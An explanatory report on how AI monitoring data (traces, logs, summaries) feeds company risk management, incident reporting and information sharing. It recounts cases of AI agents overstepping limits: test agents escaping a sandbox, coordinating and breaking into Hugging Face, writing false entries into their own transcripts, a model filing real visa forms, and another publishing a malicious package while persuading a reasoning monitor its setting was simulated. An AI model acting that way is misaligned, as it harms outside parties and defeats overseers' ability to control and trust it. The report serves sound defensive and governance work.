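# Using AI monitoring data in company risk management, regulatory reporting and information sharing

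## What AI observability is and who can use its data

AI observability is the degree to which people can tell from recorded data what an AI system did and why. Software engineers used the idea before AI companies did. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, defines it as being able to understand a system from the outside, by asking questions about it without knowing its inner workings. This is possible only if programmers have built the system to produce data about itself, called telemetry, while it runs. Telemetry consists mostly of logs (dated entries about single events), metrics (measurements such as response time) and traces.

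A trace is the ordered record of one task. Suppose a retailer's website has a customer-service agent, which is a language model connected to other software so that it can act as well as answer. A customer writes that a €40 kettle arrived broken. The agent passes the message to the model, looks up the order in a database, calls the model again with the result, mistakenly instructs the payment system to refund €400, and sends an apology. If the retailer has set up its recording well, the trace contains each of these steps, with its time, input and result.

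The metrics for that day would show little more than a slightly high refund total. With the trace, somebody can check whether the price in the database was wrong or the model misread it. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes this use in a group of agents that help to run computer systems. Engineers can connect a wrong answer to the model call, the tool call (a request to other software) or the routing decision behind it. However, each agent in that system writes its own log, so anyone following a request from one agent to the next has to join the logs first.

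Conventional software needs this kind of record less, because its behaviour follows from its inputs and fixed logic. A language model's output depends on context and partly on chance, and *AI Trust OS* (2026), a proposal for governing AI inside companies, adds that inspecting the model or the prompt is a poor way to predict it. The proposal rests on the observation that companies already collect telemetry for debugging and quality control and could reuse it for governance. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, is more cautious, noting that existing tools serve the engineers who operate agents, whereas a bank's risk controls depend on independent reviewers. Engineers need to find and fix the broken step, but reviewers also need to know what the agent was allowed to do and whether the record is complete.

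### The parties and what they want from the data

In the kettle case, a developer trained the language model, and a provider built the customer-service agent on top of it and put it on the market. The retailer, which uses the agent in its own business, is the deployer, and the customer is the user. The authority is a public body with some responsibility for what such systems do. One company can fill several of these roles. The large AI laboratories usually train models, sell them and use them internally.

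The retailer's most immediate use for the trace is its own risk management. It might cap refunds at the purchase price or take the agent offline. Authorities want the data because AI companies know far more about the technology and its risks than governments do and may be reluctant to disclose serious events unless obliged to, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Other retailers with the same agent have the same problem and may not know it yet. They, the developer and outside researchers could learn from the case without involving any authority.

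### Why testing before release is not enough

Companies commonly test AI systems before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes these tests as valuable but limited. A model may behave differently when given the same input twice, so it can handle a refund correctly in testing but incorrectly in use. Testers also work in controlled settings, and real customers write things that no tester thought of. The databases, tools and safety filters around the model add further variation.

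A more troubling reason is that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. They may therefore act differently in tests than in use, and more tests of the same kind would not show whether they do. Monitoring does not entirely avoid this problem. Rao and colleagues also cite researchers who worry that a model could change its behaviour if it detects that people are watching.

AI observability usually means post-deployment monitoring. Rao and colleagues define "post-deployment" as the period after a system has gone into at least partial operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not. They cover only the AI system and the components it directly interacts with, not effects on society and the economy. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want governments to take a broader view and combine three kinds of information: how companies build models into products,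 how people use those products, and what incidents and impacts follow. A government could then, for example, consider what monitors find in a model's written reasoning alongside figures on how fast a sector is adopting AI.

The word "post-deployment" can mislead, because some of the most serious events of 2026 happened before release. Arnold and Llerena recount that in July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. It had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. They got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to obtain the answers to the test. Because a system still being tested can harm an outside company, records of testing and internal use matter as much as records of a product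 in customers' hands.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al., March 2026) is the fullest survey so far of the obstacles to AI monitoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, drafted a set of monitoring categories from 23 papers and considered alternatives generated by three language models. It then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first two drew 33 people from federal agencies and 26 outside experts, and the third drew 157 people. In all, about 200 experts from outside government took part. Meanwhile, the reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the statements from the workshops by theme.

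This is good evidence of what worries people who work on monitoring, but much weaker evidence of how often monitoring fails, which the study did not measure. Of the 157 people at the large workshop, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors (they could choose more than one role). Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The literature search stopped in June 2025, a year before the Hugging Face break-in.

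The study's six categories answer the question of what there is to monitor. The examples on the right apply them to the refund agent.

| Category | What people measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of refunds with the right amount, before and after a change of model |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Response times, and failures of the link to the payment system |
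| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often customers give up and ask for a person |
| Security | Where attack or misuse is possible | Emails with hidden instructions to pay out money |
| Compliance | Whether the system keeps to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether the agent reveals one customer's data to another |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects downstream | Whether customers who write poor English get fewer refunds, over thousands of cases |

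The categories overlap. The hidden instruction in the email is a security matter, but the wrong refund it causes would also appear under functionality. Workshop participants talked a good deal about human factors, while the papers focused more on security. Compliance received little attention in either, although it is the category closest to regulatory reporting. The compliance difficulties people raised were mostly about what to monitor.

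Rao and colleagues also identify five groups of difficulties that affect all six categories. One group concerns trusted methods and tools. Practitioners have no agreed standards, the right measurements vary by use, and monitoring can intrude on privacy. Some participants did not know what they were supposed to do after finding an anomaly.

The next group of problems concerns visibility. Developers often cannot tell how people use their models unless deployers monitor that use and report back. The reporting channels are also immature. One participant was still unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The pace of change makes both problems worse, since vendors add features faster than deployers can adapt their monitoring, and human reviewers cannot keep up as the number of users grows.

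The remaining groups are incentives and resources. Competition rewards speed, much of the relevant information is proprietary, and participants saw little incentive to report incidents. Monitoring also costs money, especially for agents that work on long tasks, and requires staff expertise that many organisations lack. Better tools would reduce the cost but would not give companies a reason to share the findings with outsiders. One participant asked how monitoring results could become useful more broadly, for instance in incident reports, and Rao and colleagues list this among their open questions.

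### Responding, reporting and sharing

Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response use the same records and are easy to confuse. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides for a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes them by purpose, timing and direction.

Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering. It starts as soon as someone identifies the incident, and internal teams and the affected parties exchange information during the response. At the retailer, this means stopping the agent and correcting the payments.

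Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority of a qualifying event within a set period after it happens. Its purpose is oversight, and information normally flows one way, from the company to the authority.

Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that all of them can learn and prevent future incidents. It does not require an incident to trigger it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is responsible for running channels for this exchange and has no role in mandatory reporting.

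NIST warns against designing a sharing scheme that accidentally triggers reporting obligations, presumably because companies would then share less. It also warns against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond. For example, a company may report an incident to a regulator on time even though nobody knows how to stop the agent involved.

### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

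All of this depends on what counts as an incident, and definitions vary. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines incidents as events involving the use of AI agents that directly or indirectly cause harm. The €400 refund qualifies under that definition because the retailer lost money. The paper also notes that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations record near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, treats the degree to which a risk has materialised as a choice for the designers of a reporting system.

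In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defined a narrower term, "control incident", in their voluntary guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). A control incident is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the limits of the task or keep humans in oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The event may happen in development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI" because a presidential order of September 2026 requires it, but the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, as Giella (2026) reports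 in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

In the same guidance, a near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

If the refund agent simply misreads a price, it causes a loss but breaches no limit, so there is no control incident. If it finds a manager's password and uses it to approve a refund above its own ceiling, that is a control incident. If the payment system refuses the password, it is a near miss. If a customer hides an instruction in an email and the agent obeys, the action counts as instructed under the guidance, so the cause is an attack. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents in a similar way. In a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, while in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information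 is the target. The Hugging Face break-in was clearly both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident.

These distinctions are sensible, but a company can apply them only if its records are good enough. Without the trace, it can see that a payment was wrong but can't tell whether the cause was a misread price, a stolen password or a hidden instruction.

### From the record to the lesson

A wrong payment, or a much worse event, has to pass through five stages before anyone outside the company learns from it. First, the system makes a record. Second, a person or program picks an alert out of the record. Third, people in the company decide what the alert means and what to do about it. Fourth, the company reports the event if it qualifies or if the company chooses to. Fifth, somebody turns the report into a lesson that others can use.

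*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked a model during a test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. A White House task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. The guidance that defines a control incident came out about a week later.

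The chain can break at any stage. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the weakness is near the start, because the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the breach on July 16, but OpenAI did not say until July 21 that its own agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena, writing that month, still had to ask how OpenAI had detected the breach and whether its monitoring had caught it. They are at least as worried about the end of the chain. They argue that if a report stays in a state agency with little authority to act, society bears the burden of reporting and gets very little of the benefit.

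## What is recorded, who holds it and when it can serve as evidence

Whether anyone can explain the €400 refund depends on what the trace contains. OpenTelemetry publishes a common vocabulary for traces, called the semantic conventions for generative AI, so that one company's tools can read another's records. The vocabulary is new and its terms still change. For instance, the field for the model's supplier was renamed from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`.

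### Inside a trace

A trace consists of spans, each covering one step, such as a model call or a payment. Every span has a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of the step that caused it. An engineer can use these links to reconstruct the task in the right order, even if several steps ran at once. The remaining fields depend on the kind of step.

| What the field holds | Name in the conventions | Entry in the kettle case |
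|---|---|---|
| Model | `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model` | The model the agent's software asked for, and the version that answered |
| Prompt | `gen_ai.system_instructions` and `gen_ai.input.messages` | The refund rules, the customer's message and the order record |
| Answer | `gen_ai.output.messages` | The decision to refund €400 |
| Tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name` and `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | The payment tool, the order number and the amount |
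| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | The payment system's confirmation |
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.id` and `gen_ai.agent.name` | The refund agent |
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | A number that ties the customer's messages together |

The conventions distinguish the model the software requested from the model that responded, because developers often sell a model under a general name and later use that name for a newer version. If refunds start going wrong on a Tuesday, the model name in the response can show whether the model changed the night before.

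Besides the exact model version, an investigator needs the model's instructions and the version of its surrounding software. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI describes preliminary experiments on how often a model attacked systems outside its task during hacking tests. With the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's coding product, the rate could fall to less than one per cent of the rate with the plainer instructions that OpenAI uses for research models. Two log entries with the same model name can therefore come from systems that behave very differently.

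The most informative fields are often empty. By default, software that follows the conventions leaves out prompts, answers, tool arguments and tool results, since they may contain personal or confidential data. A retailer that kept the default would know that the agent called the payment tool at 14:03 and that the call succeeded, but not what amount the agent requested or what price it had read. As a compromise, a company can store the contents of these fields separately, under tighter access, and put only a reference to them in the trace.

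The conventions have fields for the agent, but programmers have to add the customer's identity themselves, using the general OpenTelemetry field `user.id`. The agent's permissions are usually stored in the payment system's settings, so a reviewer checking whether the agent broke a limit needs a copy of those settings as they were on the day the agent acted.

A trace can also look complete when it is not. The software around the model writes the trace, so if programmers forgot to instrument a tool call, the trace has no span for that call and no sign that one is missing.

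### What text, metadata and summaries can prove

A company that keeps the full text can reconstruct a single case and argue about its cause. For example, it can compare the price in the order record with the price the model used, and search the customer's email for hidden instructions. But it also has to look after a large store of personal data that takes a very long time to read.

Metadata is everything about a step except its text, such as the time, the account, the model and the tool. It is good evidence of the order and volume of activity, and it can show that a step is missing, such as a manager's approval before a large refund. It rarely shows why an agent did something. On July 19, metadata alone was enough for a security tool at OpenAI to raise an alarm about unusual identity-related calls on an internal system. Responders needed the contents of stored files, which they examined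 the next day, to connect that alarm with Hugging Face.

Aggregated summaries leave out individual cases entirely. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to learn how people use its models without having staff read their conversations. A model first extracts a few features of each conversation, such as what the user wanted. The system then groups conversations with similar features, and a model writes a title and description for each group, leaving out personal details. Clio drops groups that are too small and arranges the rest in a tree from broad topics to narrow ones. In a test on about 20,000 synthetic conversations whose topics the researchers knew, it recovered those topics with 94% accuracy.

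Summaries of this kind are good evidence of patterns across conversations. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts generating search engine spam from similar prompts. No single conversation broke the company's rules, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would probably have let them all pass.

A summary, however, proves almost nothing about a single event. The kettle refund would be grouped with other conversations about damaged goods and could not be picked out. An agent might use a manager's password only once in a million conversations, and the minimum group size would then keep that conversation out of the summary. Anyone who wants to close an account or explain a payment needs the underlying records, which may no longer exist.

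### Who holds which part

The developer of the language model receives the prompt and produces the answer, so it can record both, along with the exact model version and anything its safety filters flagged. The provider's software carries out the payment, so the developer can see the model's request for a €400 refund but not the payment itself, unless that software passes the confirmation back to the model. The provider can have the fullest trace because its software connects the model to the tools. The retailer has the order database, the bank statement and the customer's complaint, and may be the only party that knows the kettle cost €40.

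There is often a cloud host as well, which rents out the machines. Its records show which account started each machine and what that machine connected to, but they usually don't include the conversation. If the host also sells access to the model, the prompts may go to the host and never reach the developer.

Somebody has to join these pieces, and Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the challenges practitioners face. OpenTelemetry helps by letting one service pass a trace's identifier to the next. This works well inside a company, but two companies may have no reason to show each other their logs. Neil Cameron, a legal technology analyst, describes a similar split in control in the Hugging Face case. He writes in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face, OpenAI and a software supplier each controlled part of the boundary that failed, and that nobody governed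 the whole.

Under a zero-retention contract, a developer agrees to discard a business customer's prompts and the answers to them once it has delivered the answers. Customers have good confidentiality reasons to want this, but if the customer has also left content recording switched off, there may be no copy of the text.

When an employee pastes complaint letters into a personal chatbot account, the chatbot's developer holds the conversation under the employee's own name. The employer might see in its network records that a laptop connected to the chatbot, but it normally has no access to the account and may not know that any work happened there.

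Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, in which case the developer has no log of the prompts. Hugging Face ran one, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack after commercial models' safety filters blocked its requests. The filters could not distinguish somebody investigating an attack from somebody carrying one out. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), running the model on its own machines also meant that no attacker data or credentials left the company. An attacker who runs an open-weight model this way gets the same privacy, and the only log of the prompts is on a machine the attacker controls.

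### What European law requires deployers to keep

The EU AI Act fills part of this gap for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or judge creditworthiness. A refund agent or a laboratory's internal hacking test would normally fall outside this category. Article 26 sets out what deployers must do once the rules for high-risk systems apply.

The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use and, where relevant, tell the provider what it finds. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This order makes sense because the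 provider is most likely to know whether other customers have the same fault.

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 places a matching duty on providers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. A deployer whose provider stores all the logs may therefore have little to keep, and has to secure access to the provider's logs by contract.

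The Act is less exact about what a log should contain. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help identify risks and monitor operation, but it prescribes a minimum list of fields only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. A company that uses AI to sort job applications could keep six months of metadata and still be unable to explain why the system rejected a particular applicant, and it is debatable whether such logs would satisfy Article 12.

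### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face is probably the best-documented case in which investigators had to reconstruct what AI agents did from records held by several parties. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Of these tasks, 198 remain unsolved by any model, and some may be impossible. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) later established in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

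The agents executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to relate to the tests.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Responders link it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
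| July 5 | Responders find that agents have gained administrator rights on an internal software server. OpenAI takes it offline and preserves its storage. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| July 8 | Agents in the new tests reach the internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face cuts them off on July 13. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and states that it does not know which model was behind it. |
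| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | After another alert, OpenAI begins to shut down the tests. |
| July 20 | The two companies find that they are investigating the same event. |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

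Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. Its disclosure of July 16 mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, explains that at least some of these came from the agents' own logs. The agents had taken over an outside machine and used it as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary, which puts the number of recovered actions at about 17,600 between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face then matched these actions with the logs of its own servers. Without the retrieved logs, it would have known much less about what happened before the agents reached its systems.

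None of this identified the model, because a command on a server looks much the same whichever model wrote it. Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. Cameron reports that the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated, but a suspicion of that kind can't support a notification to anyone.

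OpenAI found the answer almost by accident. On July 20 its responders were going through files they had preserved from an outside storage account the agents had used, and they found credentials for Hugging Face. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about replacing them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own response. Willison (2026) picks this out as the best detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's internal software server. Any one of these matches might have been a coincidence or a false trail, but together they were strong evidence. OpenAI (2026) made its part public the next day.

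Cameron's title refers to the five days between the two companies' public statements. He dates the detection to July 16, but that was the day of the disclosure. Hugging Face had shut the agents out on July 13, so it spent a week dealing with an attacker it could not identify. Cameron is still right on the larger point that a victim may have to decide whether to notify clients, insurers or authorities while another company holds the facts that would show what kind of event it was.

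### What the transcripts added

OpenAI then gave outsiders access to records that Hugging Face never had. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August and published their findings on August 26. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files.

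OpenAI set the period under study, June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the damage. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

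The transcripts were most useful for understanding why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The agents wrongly believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Server logs could hardly have shown this, because searching for a solution and searching for information about the grader involve much the same commands. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but there was no better evidence.

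The transcripts began with the original task, so they also showed that OpenAI had told each agent to use only one specified flaw. A company would need this kind of evidence to show that an action was uninstructed, as the October guidance on control incidents requires. This case is slightly less clear because agents on the message board also gave one another assignments and may have treated these as instructions, but no human operator or outside attacker had ordered the break-in.

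The transcripts were hard to analyze because most were extremely long, many of them millions of tokens (the chunks of text in which models read and write). The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. One of these agents initially missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to state explicitly that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one.

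GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it deliberately misled them, although they noticed no instance of this. Their numbers are somewhat reliable because they checked several by other means. Their anecdotes are weaker evidence because in many cases nobody had time to read the whole transcript.

### Coverage, retention and time

A record supports a conclusion only if people know how much of the activity it covers. Wijk and colleagues checked the coverage of their transcripts by picking 100 random messages from the message board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimate that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. They could do this only because they had two separate records of the same events.

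The first collection OpenAI supplied, of about 285 transcripts, was less suitable. OpenAI had assembled it by searching for signs of the intrusion that it already knew about, so the collection would have missed activity that left none of those signs. For the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, chosen only because the agent had contacted the board. Some of these were also in the first set.

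More evidence lay outside both companies. In September, three founders of a small software company learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While investigating, they and other researchers found that the agents had left pieces of code on a public web service. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* presents more than 80,000 of these. Hugging Face replied that the pieces duplicated material it already had and that it had revoked the credentials in July. But it had not known about this collection, which had been open to anyone for over two months.

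How long a company keeps its logs limits how far back an investigation can go. OpenAI eventually found that agents had first written a file to its internal server on April 20, three months before it knew of any connection with Hugging Face. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost the earliest records. The six-month retention period in Article 26 would have been long enough here, but only narrowly if the discovery had come in autumn.

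Some material disappears much sooner. The agents worked in temporary computing environments, and a restart could wipe part of the record. Most transcripts are missing a small amount of activity, and an unknown share break off early. A large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Making copies before cleaning up also matters. OpenAI both preserved and removed the files in the outside storage account, and those files led it to Hugging Face.

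The research model is also evidence, but the investigators could not run it again to test their explanations. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and locked its files away, which was a reasonable precaution, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't run it either.

OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions, which the company said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues worked out their own method and checked it against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times.

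When events happen minutes apart, a small clock error can make them appear in the wrong order. On July 11 an agent uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35, and at 04:38 a Hugging Face server disclosed internal data in response. If the server's clock had run five minutes slow, the disclosure would have been recorded at 04:33, before the upload that caused it. Companies avoid this by setting all their machines to a common time source and recording times in one time zone, normally UTC. Sequence numbers also help because they preserve the order of entries even when a clock is wrong.

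### Tampering and attribution

The agents had an unusual reason to interfere with the record, because they expected the grader to read it. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these entries were small, obvious tests. The investigators searched for subtler or larger falsification and found none, but a well-made forgery is hard to find. They also cannot rule out changes to the message board, because agents had administrator rights on the system that held it by July 19, a day before OpenAI made its copy.

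OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with false entries in the transcripts that the investigators received, unless those transcripts differ from the logs OpenAI means. Anyone relying on the transcripts as evidence would want to know whether they are the same records as those logs.

Companies usually protect log entries by sending them immediately to a separate system where the agent cannot change or delete them. They can also add to each entry a short code computed from the previous entry, so that a later change to one breaks the sequence. Neither measure helps if an entry was false when it was written. To check for that, investigators need a second record of the same action from a source the agent does not control, such as the host machine or the network. OpenAI says it is installing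 more sensors on its host machines, which could provide such a record, although it describes their purpose as detection.

Even a record that nobody has falsified may not establish who acted. Before July 5, many of OpenAI's research agents shared one set of credentials for the internal software server, so they could not be distinguished by their credentials alone. OpenAI later removed the shared credentials from new research workloads. The problem was worse at Hugging Face, where the agents used customers' credentials, so a log entry under one of those accounts would point to a customer who had done nothing. Hugging Face also wrote of "the agent" in the singular, although the transcripts showed about 700 agents.

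A company can solve much of this internally by giving each agent run its own identity and short-lived credentials, and by recording which person or team started it. An investigator can then trace an action to a run, and the run to a model version, a set of instructions and the person or team responsible. Outside the company, an investigator can usually trace an action only to an internet address or a stolen account. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it because the operator had kept its records, noticed its own part and contacted Hugging Face. An attacker running an open-weight model on rented machines would have done none of those things, and Hugging Face might still not know who was responsible.

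## How an alert becomes a decision inside a company

Even a complete record is useful only if someone notices what matters in it. A large AI service records far more than its staff can read, so software has to pick out the entries that deserve attention. Security teams have used software this way for years, and AI companies have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guide to incident response (SP 800-61r3), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. Every refund by the retailer's agent is an event. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so the €400 refund is an adverse event. A cybersecurity incident endangers information or a system, or breaks the law or a security policy. If the agent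 used a manager's password to approve the refund, the retailer has an incident, but somebody has to analyse the adverse event to find that out.

OpenAI's plan for safety incidents accepts alerts from automated monitoring, employees and users, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The retailer might have a rule that flags any refund above the purchase price, and a second language model that reads transcripts. Customers will also report problems, though few will report a refund that is too large. The rule is cheap and predictable but catches only problems somebody anticipated. The model can catch more unusual problems, but it costs more and its mistakes are less predictable.

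### The arithmetic of triage

Triage is difficult mainly because serious cases are rare. Suppose a service has 20 million sessions a day, of which one in a million is serious. Its detector catches 95% of the serious cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions. A second, independent check examines everything the detector flags. Of those sessions, it catches 95% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

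| Point in the process | Serious cases | Harmless sessions | Share that is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions in a day | 20 | about 20 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 19 | about 20,000 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| Flagged again by the second check | about 18 | about 200 | about 1 in 12 |

About 99.9% of the alerts from this seemingly excellent detector are false. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alert, reviewing them all without the second check takes about 1,670 hours a day, which is more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. With the second check, two or three people can do it. But five minutes is optimistic for alerts about agents, because one task can run for many hours. At an hour per alert, the company would need 27 people a day even with the second check.

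The false-alarm rate matters more for staffing than the catch rate. Halving the detector's false alarms halves the queue, while raising its catch rate from 95% to 99% finds less than one extra case a day. But the two checks together miss about two serious cases a day, or roughly 700 a year, and the company won't know which sessions they were. A company can estimate how many cases it misses by running known cases through its monitors and counting how many are flagged.

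The calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for help with a poisoning scene, and the first check wrongly flags the request. If both checks read only the conversation, the second is likely to make the same mistake. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, reviewers would face 4,000 of them a day. A second check that uses different evidence, such as the retailer's bank records, is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

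Monitors do not miss incidents at random, and a 95% catch rate is less reassuring if the missed 5% includes the worst cases. In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic later tested new monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact caught two but missed the one on PyPI. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this.

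### When does the company know?

Some reporting rules count the deadline from when a company becomes aware of an incident. In the example, that could be when the detector flags a session, when the second check also flags it, or when a person confirms that the case is real.

If the detector's flag counts as knowledge, the company starts about 20,000 deadlines a day, almost all unnecessary. If only a person's confirmation counts, a company with too few reviewers learns of its incidents later, so its deadlines also start later. Suppose reviewers can handle 150 of the 218 daily alerts. The queue then grows by 68 a day, and after a month a new alert waits about two weeks to be opened. A serious case could sit in that queue while the company truthfully says that no employee knew of it. Whatever the law requires, the company should record when each step happened, from the detector's flag to a person's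 confirmation, so that an authority can tell whether a delay came from a difficult investigation or a neglected queue.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI staff halt a research run if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This is a good rule, but it depends on having few false alerts. If every review in the example took the full half hour, about five alerts would be open at any moment with the second check, and more than 400 without it. With that many open, reviewers would either halt a lot of harmless work or start dismissing alerts too quickly.

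### Severity and a named owner

Once a reviewer has confirmed a case, the company gives it a severity level, which determines who takes charge and how fast they must act. The scale below is an example for the refund agent. Real companies define their levels differently.

| Level | What happened | Owner | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The agent refunds the wrong amount once | Product engineer | Correct the payment and look for the fault |
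| 3 | It overpays 300 customers in a day | Head of customer service | Cap refunds the same day |
| 2 | It uses a manager's password to exceed its limit | Head of security | Take the agent offline within the hour |
| 1 | It enters another company's systems | Chief executive | Stop all agents, warn the other company and check reporting duties |

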